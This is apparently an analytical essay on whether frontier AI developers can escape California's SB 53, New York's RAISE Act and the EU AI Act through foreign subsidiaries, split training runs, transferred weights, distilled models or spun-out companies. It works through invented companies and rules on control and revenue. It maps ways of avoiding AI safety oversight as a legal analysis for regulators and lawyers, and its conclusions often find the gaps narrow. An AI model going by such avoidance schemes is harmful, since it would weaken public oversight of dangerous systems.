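# Foreign subsidiaries and corporate restructuring as ways around frontier AI laws

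## The duties at stake and the five ways a law can attach to a developer

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. California passed the first one in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and the European Union's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Each law applies to a developer because of some fact, such as where it trains a model or where it offers one. A company that can change that fact might escape the law, and it could try to do so by moving the work into a foreign subsidiary or splitting it off into a separate company.

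Whether that succeeds depends on the wording of each law and the details of each structure. The gain to a company depends on the duties it would avoid, which are lighter than the word "regulation" may suggest.

### What the laws require

The two state laws, California's (in Counsel Stack's copy of the code) and New York's amended RAISE Act (in the State Senate's published text), share their main definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model. The heavier duties apply only to a large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

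Both laws aim at catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

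A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must also follow that framework. This requirement gives the duty most of its force, because neither state sets a safety standard of its own, but either can sue a company for departing from its published framework.

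Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the release of a new frontier model. A smaller developer has to provide only basic product information, namely the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison of the two statutes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats their requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

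California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York gives it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

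California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require a large frontier developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. Only the California law protects whistleblowers.

Only New York has a provision like section 1428, which bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and pay their share of the supervising office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, offices and contacts. Under the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a privately held developer must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership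 of the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. A registered developer that moved its model into another company would therefore trigger a new filing.

The EU rules go further. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk once training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

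A company outside the two state laws would not have to disclose its risk assessments, publish a justification for changes to its safety framework within 30 days, or report safety incidents to officials within three days. It would also save some money, but penalties in both states are capped at a few million dollars per violation, so a company with billions in revenue would probably care more about secrecy and freedom to act. A company outside the EU Act would also avoid duties to test its models and reduce their risks.

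The gain from avoiding these laws could grow, since New York's supervising office may add reporting and publication requirements by rule, without a new statute. California's legislature also passed a much heavier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 left out that bill's requirements for a full shutdown capability, safety protocols before training begins, and annual independent audits. A company that restructures now may be more concerned with avoiding future duties like these than with avoiding the present ones.

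### Licence, registration and transparency duty

A licence requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority has examined the applicant and given permission, which it can refuse. Registration requires a company to identify itself, and perhaps to pay a fee, but the authority cannot refuse a company that completes the paperwork. A transparency duty requires a company to publish or report certain facts about an activity it does not need permission for.

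These differences affect how officials learn of an offshore structure. Before a model exists, a licensing authority can ask who owns the applicant and where it will train the model. Under a transparency law, officials depend much more on the company's own view of whether the law covers it, and a company that has restructured to avoid the law will presumably file nothing.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both impose transparency duties, but only the RAISE Act also requires registration. Section 1428 forbids the activity to anyone without a current statement, but it is not a licensing rule because no official approves or rejects the developer. A company meets the section's requirements by filing accurately and paying. The EU Act does not license general-purpose models either. Its closest equivalent to registration is the Article 52 duty to notify the European Commission of a model that meets the systemic-risk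 threshold. The duties to evaluate models and reduce risks form a separate category because they govern the provider's conduct as well as its disclosures.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature sent to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 was stricter than the current law. It prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and identified large developers by their spending on compute. The March 2026 amendment repealed that text and replaced it with a new article. Comparisons written before then, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, describe a version that will never take effect.

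### Where the laws stand in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Alston & Bird) and its amendment on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services, which houses the supervising office, directs large frontier developers to register by 1 January. Summaries of internal-use risk are due within 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to the compliance guide in the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so those for the first quarter of 2027 are due by 30 April. According to the same guide, the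 state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

Illinois joins the two states at the start of 2027. Its SB 315 resembles the California law but adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In the EU, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later.

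No federal statute overrides the state laws. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) still described states on 2 December as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The main attempts to override them in the past year have come from the executive branch, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes them. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. A White House framework of 20 March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a federal scheme would override some state AI laws where they conflict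 with it.

An executive order can send government lawyers to court, but it does not itself repeal a state statute. The Justice Department joined a legal challenge to Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a similar challenge. That possibility is a reason to recheck the laws' status before relying on it, but not to treat either law as void today.

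Congress could change the law more thoroughly. An earlier attempt to block state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a 10-year moratorium on them from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. How "new" would apply to duties already in force is open to argument. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning that clause into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive, Broadband Breakfast reported, but the full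 text was still not public ten days later. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, but their AI policy is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Both state laws also make a narrower allowance for federal rules. The responsible state office may designate a federal incident-reporting regime that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer may then choose to comply with that instead. This would replace only the state incident reports, and the developer's other duties would still apply.

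### The five hooks

A hook is the fact that brings a developer under a law. There are five candidates:

- Incorporation: the company came into being under the law of the state or country concerned.
- Doing business: the company has offices, staff, customers or other regular dealings there.
- Training location: the work of developing the model takes place there.
- Compute ownership: the company owns or controls the computers that do the training.
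- Sale in a market: someone offers the model to users there. "Sale" is shorthand, since a free release can count as well.

A company can change some of these connections far more easily than others. Incorporating a subsidiary abroad takes some paperwork, but a developer that wants to avoid a law covering everyone who sells in a market has to give up its customers there.

| Hook | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
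|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Not stated | No | No; the provider's place of establishment is irrelevant |
| Doing business | Not stated | Only through the model, if it is "operating" in New York | No |
| Training location | Not stated | Yes, if development happens wholly or partly in New York | No |
| Compute ownership | Not stated | No | No |
| Sale in a market | Not stated | Yes, if the developer deploys the model in New York | Yes, on placing the model on the Union market |

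The definitions in California's SB 53 describe a developer by what it trains and how much its corporate group earns, and they don't mention location. Morrison Foerster concludes that the law may therefore apply outside California. A state's power has limits, but these definitions don't contain them.

New York's section 1425 limits the RAISE Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Any one of the three is enough, and each applies to the model. Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes the law as covering developers who make their models available in New York, which includes deployment but omits development and operation.

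Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so training a model in Europe does not by itself bring a developer under the Act.

None of the three laws relies on incorporation or on compute ownership. Other rules do, export controls among them.

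### Companies in a group, and an invented example

A parent company controls another company, called a subsidiary, usually by holding most or all of its shares. The parent can choose the subsidiary's directors, but the subsidiary is a separate legal person that signs its own contracts, owns its own property and is ordinarily the only one liable for its debts. A branch is an office of the same company in another place, so its acts are legally the company's own.

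"Affiliate" is the broadest of these terms. Under both state laws, two companies are affiliates if one controls the other, or if a third controls both, directly or through intermediaries. A parent, its subsidiary and the subsidiary's sister company are all affiliates of one another. A spun-out company is one that a former parent has separated from itself. The former parent often keeps some tie, such as a minority stake, a licence to the technology or a supply contract, and it can be hard to say whether it still has enough control to make the two companies affiliates.

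Three invented companies show how these relations matter under the law. Alder is a parent company in San Francisco with $6 billion in annual revenue. Alder Offshore is its wholly owned subsidiary, incorporated abroad, with no revenue. Birch, which has $120 million in annual revenue, was spun out of Alder, and Alder still owns 30% of it.

Suppose Alder wants a new model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, 20% above the threshold in the state laws. It could arrange the work in four ways, which differ in which company trains the model, how much control Alder has over that company, and whether anyone outside the group receives the model.

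- Structure A: Alder Offshore trains the model from start to finish, and Alder sells it.
- Structure B: Alder Offshore pretrains the model, the first stage, in which it learns from a mass of text and other data. This takes 8 × 10^25 operations. Alder then adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and reward. Each company stays below 10^26 in its own share of the work, and the two shares together exceed it.
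- Structure C: Birch trains the whole model and licenses it to Alder.
- Structure D: Alder Offshore trains the whole model, and only the group uses it. Alder's engineers may rely on it every day, but no customer ever gets access.

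## Which company in a group counts as the developer

A corporate group can have one company pay for a model's training, another carry it out and a third sell the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their duties on a "frontier developer", and a company's part in the training determines whether it is one. The EU AI Act places its duties on a "provider", and a company's status as a provider depends on who had the model made and who put it on the market.

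### A parent that orders the training

Both state laws define a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The rest of the definition, in Counsel Stack's copy of the California code, requires the person to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the 10^26 threshold. Because intention is enough, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, long before it has carried out that many operations.

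In structure A, Alder Offshore trains the whole model, so it "has trained" a frontier model and meets the definition. Being incorporated abroad makes no difference at this step. Whether Alder itself meets the definition depends on what "initiated" means, and neither law defines the word.

"Initiated" could mean starting a run that has not yet finished. In that case it only adds the unfinished training that "has trained" leaves out, and it would not cover Alder, which did not start a run itself. It could also mean causing a run to begin, which would cover a parent that orders its subsidiary to train a model. The phrase "intends to use" gives some support to the narrower meaning because it also concerns unfinished training. But people ordinarily say that someone initiated a project when they set others to work on it, and the narrower meaning would move the duties from the company that decides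 what to do with a model to whichever company it hired. The broader meaning seems more likely, though neither statute settles the question.

Alder would also have to meet the quantity condition, which requires it to have "used" the computing power. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company is plainly using them, so use can't depend on owning the machines. A parent that pays for a run and directs it has a similar claim to be the user, unlike one that only holds shares in the subsidiary and hears about the run afterwards.

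A regulator would therefore want to know who approved the budget, who signed the contract for the computers, who chose the data and the design, and who could have stopped the training run. Alder Offshore has no revenue, so the money came from another company in the group, and the approval papers will probably show what Alder asked for in return.

When a company hires an unrelated contractor to train a model, both can also count as frontier developers. The contractor trained the model, the customer arguably initiated the training, and neither definition limits a model to one frontier developer. A joint venture that trains a model through its own company is a frontier developer. Its partners may also be developers if they ordered the training run, but a partner that put in money and left every decision to the others has a good argument that it is not one.

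Structure C depends on the same facts. If Birch decided to train a model for its own business and later licensed it to Alder, Birch alone is the developer. If Alder commissioned the model, specified it and paid for the run, Alder may have initiated the training. Alder's 30% stake in Birch doesn't decide whether it did.

The meaning of "initiated" also affects the transparency report. A frontier developer owes that report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. In structure A, Alder sells the model. If Alder is not a frontier developer, only Alder Offshore could owe the report, and it might argue that it gave the model to its parent, not to a third party. Under the broader meaning of "initiated", Alder is both the developer and the seller, so that argument doesn't help the group.

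### The EU's "has developed"

Article 3(3) of the EU AI Act avoids much of this argument by defining a provider as a person that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A parent that orders a model from its subsidiary has clearly had one developed.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover almost exactly this case. If one company develops a model on behalf of another, and the second company places it on the market, the second company is the provider. In structure A, the provider is Alder. When a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

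The EU wording is narrower than the state wording in one respect, because a company that has a model made is a provider only if it also places the model on the market. A contractor that trains a model for a customer does not become the provider just by training it, but would probably be a frontier developer under the state laws. The states may find several responsible companies where the Commission normally looks for one.

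In structure C, which company is the provider again depends on whether Birch built the model on Alder's behalf. If it did, and Alder sells the model under its own name, Alder is the provider. If Birch built the model on its own account, Birch may be the provider as the upstream supplier, depending on where and on what terms it supplies the model.

A company does not become the provider of a model just by belonging to the same group as the provider, but group membership does affect who supervises products built on the model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office oversees AI systems built by the model's provider or a company in its group, while national authorities supervise most others.

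### Training split between two companies

In structure B, Alder Offshore uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and Alder uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Only their combined total exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

The finished model is very likely a frontier model. SB 53 counts the computing used for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". That wording doesn't require the same company to do both stages.

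The frontier developer is harder to identify. The definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". If it is read to count only each company's own operations, neither company reaches the threshold. Under California law, the model would then be a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would owe any duties for it.

The whole-model reading is based on the end of the same sentence, which measures the person's computing power against "the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)". Subdivision (i) includes the original run, whoever made it. Alder would therefore count Alder Offshore's 8 × 10^25 operations along with its own, reach 1.2 × 10^26 and become a frontier developer.

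The whole-model reading would cover too many other companies. A start-up that downloaded a free model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with another 10^21 would be a frontier developer, even though it had added only one part in 300,000. The burden would be fairly light, since a company with modest revenue has to produce only the basic transparency report and incident reports. But the whole-model reading also makes the words "the person has used" almost redundant. For unrelated companies, the own-compute reading is probably better.

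But Alder Offshore is Alder's subsidiary, and Alder wanted a 1.2 × 10^26-operation model from the beginning. If Alder initiated the pretraining and used the computers through Alder Offshore, it has itself used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations and would be a frontier developer even on the own-compute reading. To escape SB 53 by splitting the work, Alder would have to persuade a court both to count each company's operations separately and to treat the pretraining as Alder Offshore's own project. The second would be hard to argue if the group's planning documents describe a single model.

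The history of California's bills doesn't resolve the ambiguity. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the initial definition in the vetoed SB 1047 covered a model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. Alder's 4 × 10^25 operations would have exceeded that threshold, but Alder Offshore's base model would have been too small to be a covered model. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

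California officials cannot easily fix the problem themselves. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature removed that power and replaced it with annual recommendations from a state agency. A clearer answer would have to come from a court or a new statute.

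### New York's "group of persons acting in concert"

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two definitions as California's statute, and so the same ambiguity, but it also defines "person". The definition covers individuals, companies, partnerships, joint ventures, syndicates and any "group of persons acting in concert".

If Alder and Alder Offshore train one model under a common plan, they can together count as one "person" that has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That person is a frontier developer under either reading of the compute condition. Splitting the training between a parent and its subsidiary therefore looks like a poor way to avoid the RAISE Act.

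The Act doesn't define acting in concert. A parent and a wholly owned subsidiary working on the same model are about as clear a case as there is. Birch is harder to classify. Companies that license technology to each other cooperate in some sense, but an ordinary licence can't be enough, or the law would treat every supplier and its customers as one company. An agreement to train one model in stages, with each company performing a share of the operations, would be much stronger evidence that they were acting in concert.

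A group of companies has no legal personality of its own, and the Act does not specify which member must publish the safety framework or file the disclosure statement. New York's supervising office can make rules, an option that California gave up, so it could specify which member must file. Anyone judging a structure should therefore check the office's current rules.

SB 53's definitions do not include "person", but a general definition elsewhere in California's codes could supply one. That definition would close the gap in structure B only if it applied to this part of the code and covered several persons acting together. A definition that only confirmed that companies and partnerships count as persons would not help. A lawyer who wanted to rely on the own-compute reading would first need to check that no definition covering persons acting together applies.

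### The EU's one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

In structure B, Alder used 4 × 10^25 operations to modify the model, which is more than a third of the original 8 × 10^25 (about 2.7 × 10^25). Alder would therefore count as the provider of the modified model if it places that model on the EU market.

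Alder might try to avoid this result by shifting more of the work abroad. If Alder Offshore used 9 × 10^25 operations and Alder used 3 × 10^25, the total would be unchanged and Alder would have used exactly a third of the original model's compute. The indicative test requires more than a third, so Alder would narrowly avoid meeting it.

That adjustment probably wouldn't help, because the test applies only to a modifier that is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. The Commission decides case by case whether the two are distinct, and considers control of the model's weights an important factor. If Alder had the base model developed for it, Alder developed its own model in two stages rather than modifying somebody else's. The Commission treats everything that a provider does after the start of the main pretraining run, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the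 life of one model. Alder would then be the provider of the whole 1.2 × 10^26-operation model, however the group divided the work.

Alder might prefer to be a modifier, since a modifier has less to document. Its technical documentation needs to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If the Commission accepted Alder as a separate modifier, Alder could avoid disclosing the pretraining data, which is likely to be most of the data. Its safety duties would not be reduced in the same way. The base model is eight times over the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a company that becomes a provider by modifying such a model must meet the systemic-risk duties for the modified model and notify the Commission.

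If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Alder could hardly claim not to know about its own subsidiary's work, and it would use twelve times the substitute figure anyway.

The one-third rule is the European Commission's interpretation and does not appear in the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the rule and adds that the guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines in the meantime. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to pass the one-third mark, and it left open changing its approach as developers use more compute to modify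 models.

It is unclear whether the Commission has already changed the guidelines. They are dated 18 July 2025, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), written two weeks later, gives the same date and predicts further revisions. Mayer Brown (2026), however, lists guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules as published on 18 July 2026, exactly a year later. The later date may be a mistake, but anyone applying the one-third figure to a company should check for a newer text first.

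### Transferred weights

A group could also train a model in one company and move the finished weights to another. Suppose Alder Offshore trains the whole model and sells the weights to Birch, which offers them to customers without further training. Birch is not a frontier developer under either state law because it has not trained the model or initiated its training, even though it now decides who can use the model. Alder Offshore is still a frontier developer after the sale, because "has trained" covers past training.

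The sale to Birch would itself count as deployment, since Birch is a third party that receives the model for use, so Alder Offshore would owe a transparency report when it sold the model. An exception covers transfers whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and a group might claim it by describing the recipient as a development partner. After the sale, the state duties would still fall on a company that no longer controlled the model. New York's 2025 bill had a rule for transfers, but the legislature deleted it.

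One sentence in New York's section 1428 might apply to Birch. It allows a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York without the required disclosure statement. But the Act doesn't define a large frontier model, and it requires the statement only from large frontier developers, so Birch would have a strong argument that it had nothing to file.

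For the EU's systemic-risk threshold, a company that starts from existing weights, or merges the weights of several models, must count the operations that went into all of them. If it merges two models of 7 × 10^24 operations each, both below the threshold, the result counts as 1.4 × 10^25, which is above it. The state laws refer to "the original training run" in the singular and are less clear about mergers.

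### Distilled models

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less compute, so a company might keep a covered model in-house and sell only a student that falls below the thresholds.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total need not include the compute used to train the teacher, but it does include the compute used to generate private training data, even data the company later discards. Suppose Alder Offshore uses 2 × 10^24 operations to have the teacher write training text and another 6 × 10^24 to train the student on it. The student's total is 8 × 10^24, just under the systemic-risk threshold, even if training the teacher took 10^27 operations.

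The student would still be a general-purpose model with the ordinary EU duties, and the Commission could designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities. The guidelines also leave some doubt about whether the student is a separate model. They mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends, and they treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. A student that a provider makes from its own teacher might count as later development of the teacher, and the teacher's duties would then extend to it.

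The two state laws probably don't cover the student model. It has its own training run, and the teacher's computing operations are hard to describe as part of that run or as a modification of an earlier model. According to JD Supra, New York's earlier text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but the rewritten Act has no such provision.

The teacher model remains a frontier model, and the company that trained it remains a frontier developer. If that company also meets the revenue test, it must still have a safety framework and report on the risks of using the teacher internally. Selling only the student model removes the need for a transparency report on the product customers receive.

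### The company named in the documents

A published framework, or a signature on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, can show which company in a group accepts responsibility. But neither determines who is legally responsible, because a parent that initiated the training is a frontier developer even if the framework names only its subsidiary.

The transparency report may not identify the company. New York requires it to include the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, but not the developer's legal name, so a group that shares one website could publish a complete report under a brand name. The disclosure statement under section 1428 is more useful because it names the company, and New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed. If Alder Offshore is on that list and Alder isn't, an official will know which company the group regards as the developer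 and can check this against the budgets and contracts for the run.

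## How revenue and control separate a subsidiary from a spun-out company

The heavier state duties depend on the $500 million revenue threshold. California's enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies that threshold to a developer "together with its affiliates collectively", and New York uses the same words.

Alder Offshore has no revenue of its own, but Alder controls it, so the two are affiliates and the law counts their revenue together. With Alder's $6 billion, the total is twelve times the threshold. It would be the same wherever Alder Offshore was incorporated and whichever company in the group received the income.

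Birch's own revenue is $120 million, about a quarter of the threshold. If Alder controls Birch, the total is $6.12 billion and Birch is large. If Alder doesn't control Birch, none of Alder's revenue counts, not even a portion matching its 30% shareholding.

Control over Birch matters most when Birch trained the model on its own account. If Alder initiated the training, Alder is itself a frontier developer, and its own revenue makes it a large one.

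Neither law defines "gross revenues". The term isn't limited to AI revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would count its grocery sales. Money from investors is not revenue in the ordinary sense. Payments between affiliates are harder to classify. A group with $460 million in sales to outsiders and $60 million in internal licence fees would exceed the threshold if a court added together each company's revenue, but not if it first removed the internal payments.

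### What "control" could mean

The two state laws also don't define "control", so a court would probably look at how other laws use the word. The closest match is Rule 405 under the federal Securities Act of 1933, which defines an affiliate in almost the same words as they do. It defines control as the "power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company. That power can come from voting shares, a contract or something else, and the rule doesn't require any particular percentage of shares.

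Banking law sets a numerical threshold for control. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls another if it owns or can vote 25% or more of any class of the other's voting shares, or if it controls the election of most of the other's directors. The Federal Reserve can also find control below 25% when a company has a "controlling influence" over the other's management or policies. Its rules presume such influence when a smaller stake is combined in certain ways with board seats, contractual restrictions or a large volume of business between the two companies.

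If Alder's 30% stake carries votes, Birch is automatically an affiliate under the banking test. Under the securities test, the answer depends on who holds the other 70%. If one investor holds 60%, that investor controls Birch and Alder probably doesn't. If thousands of small shareholders hold the rest, Alder can outvote them all whenever fewer than 43% of their shares are voted.

With 49% of the shares, Alder would lose a contested vote only if holders of about 96% of the other shares voted against it. This gives Alder control in practice when the other shares are spread among many holders, but may not when a single investor holds the remaining 51%.

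The securities test seems more likely to apply, because the state definitions of "affiliate" closely follow its wording. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help an official who argued that a large minority stake is enough for control. Birch could reply that Congress chose the 25% line for banks, and that a legislature wanting a fixed percentage for AI developers would have written one.

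New York may be somewhat less predictable. Its supervising office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers, and the state's Insurance Law presumes that a holder of 10% or more of a company's voting shares controls it. The RAISE Act doesn't adopt that presumption, but the office can make rules, and its staff would already know the 10% test.

### Board seats, vetoes, licences and computers

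A right to appoint most of Birch's directors would give Alder control under either test, even with a small stake. One seat out of seven would give it only information and a chance to persuade the other directors.

Some vetoes give an investor more control than others. Minority investors commonly ask for a veto over the sale of the company or the issue of new shares, which mainly protects the value of their investment. A veto over the annual budget, the choice of chief executive or the start of a training run affects how the business is run. Such a veto isn't quite a right to make these decisions, but if Birch can't adopt a budget or hire a chief executive without Alder's consent, Alder can withhold consent until it gets the ones it wants.

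If Birch gives Alder an exclusive licence to its model, Alder determines most of Birch's income. But so does any dominant customer, and courts don't ordinarily treat a customer as a controller. The case for control is stronger if the licence also lets Alder set the model's specifications, approve its release or take over the weights when Birch misses a deadline.

Dependence on Alder's computers works in a similar way. If Birch can move its training to another supplier within a few weeks, the contract is an ordinary purchase. But if Alder can cut off the machines at short notice and no other supplier has enough of them, Alder can stop any project it dislikes. It is uncertain whether that amounts to directing Birch's policies, and evidence that Alder had used the threat of a cutoff would matter a great deal.

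| Alder's position in Birch | Power to direct (securities law) | Banking law |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of votes; another investor has 60% | Probably no control | Control, at 25% |
| 30% of votes; the rest scattered | Arguable | Control, at 25% |
| 49% of votes; another investor has 51% | Probably no control | Control, at 25% |
| 49% of votes; the rest scattered | Probably control | Control, at 25% |
| 10% of votes and the right to appoint most directors | Control | Control, through the board |
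| 30% of shares without votes, an exclusive licence, and Alder's computers | Depends on the contracts | Only on a finding of controlling influence |

An official therefore cannot determine Birch's status from the share register alone. They would also want to see the shareholders' agreement, the licence, the computing contract, any side letters, and board minutes from a time when the two companies disagreed.

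### Owners in common

Two companies can be affiliates when neither owns a share of the other. It is enough that the same individual or company controls both.

Two companies can remain under common control even after a spin-off that looks complete. Suppose Alder gives up its 30% stake by distributing the Birch shares to its own shareholders. If Alder's founder holds most of the votes in Alder and ends up with most of the votes in Birch, both companies are under common control and Alder's $6 billion still counts toward Birch's revenue. If there are many shareholders and nobody controls either company, Alder's revenue no longer counts toward Birch's.

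Elon Musk led both xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the rocket company SpaceX before xAI merged into SpaceX in 2026. If he also controlled both, they were already affiliates, and SpaceX's revenue already counted towards xAI's size. In that case, the merger did not change the result of the revenue test.

### Minority stakes in real laboratories

OpenAI's two major shareholders have stakes of similar size but different powers. When it reorganized in October 2025, OpenAI said that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and would appoint its directors. Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27%, according to Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*. The foundation controls the operating company through its power to appoint the board, which Microsoft's slightly larger stake does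 not provide by itself.

The 27% figure is calculated as if all convertible securities had already become ordinary shares, so it may not be Microsoft's share of the votes, which a court would need to apply the banking test. OpenAI's own revenue is well above $500 million, so its size under the state laws doesn't depend on Microsoft's voting share. The investor's voting share would matter if a laboratory with Birch's revenue had the same arrangement.

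Vaithyanathan reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found Microsoft had a high degree of "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, because it had invested in OpenAI, had informal access to its governance, was its exclusive supplier of computing, and held an exclusive licence to its intellectual property. The authority nevertheless concluded that this fell short of de facto control, meaning control in practice. Alder might keep most of these ties with Birch.

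The authority gave particular weight to changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI had raised money from other investors and arranged bank credit. Microsoft was no longer its exclusive computing supplier and had only a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI build capacity with other partners. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025. For Birch, a second computing supplier and a second source of funds would be good evidence of independence.

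The authority also cleared Microsoft's deal with Mistral and Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because it found no relevant merger situation in either. Regulators in four jurisdictions considered eight deals between laboratories and large technology companies and found nearly all of them outside merger law. Brazil, however, ordered a review of Microsoft's deal with the AI company Inflection because the deal's economic substance resembled an ordinary acquisition.

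None of this binds a court in California or New York. Merger law uses control to identify transactions that bring about a change competition officials should review, while the state AI laws use it to determine whose revenue to count, and a court could read "control" more broadly for that purpose. The British decision would still help Birch's lawyers, because the regulator considered a minority stake, an exclusive licence and dependence on computing together and found no control.

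### The preceding calendar year

Whether a company counts as large depends on its revenue in the previous year, so an independent company can grow quickly and stay below the threshold for a while. Suppose Alder doesn't control Birch, and Birch's revenue rises from $120 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027. Birch does not become large until 1 January 2028, but neither statute then gives it a grace period to write its safety framework. If Birch releases a model on 30 December 2027, it must provide only basic product information, but if it waits until 2 January, it must also summarize its risk assessments.

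An independent company founded in January 2027 has no 2026 revenue, so it can't be large before 2028, whatever it earns in its first year. But if Alder forms another offshore subsidiary in March 2027, Alder's 2026 revenue makes that subsidiary large as soon as it becomes a frontier developer.

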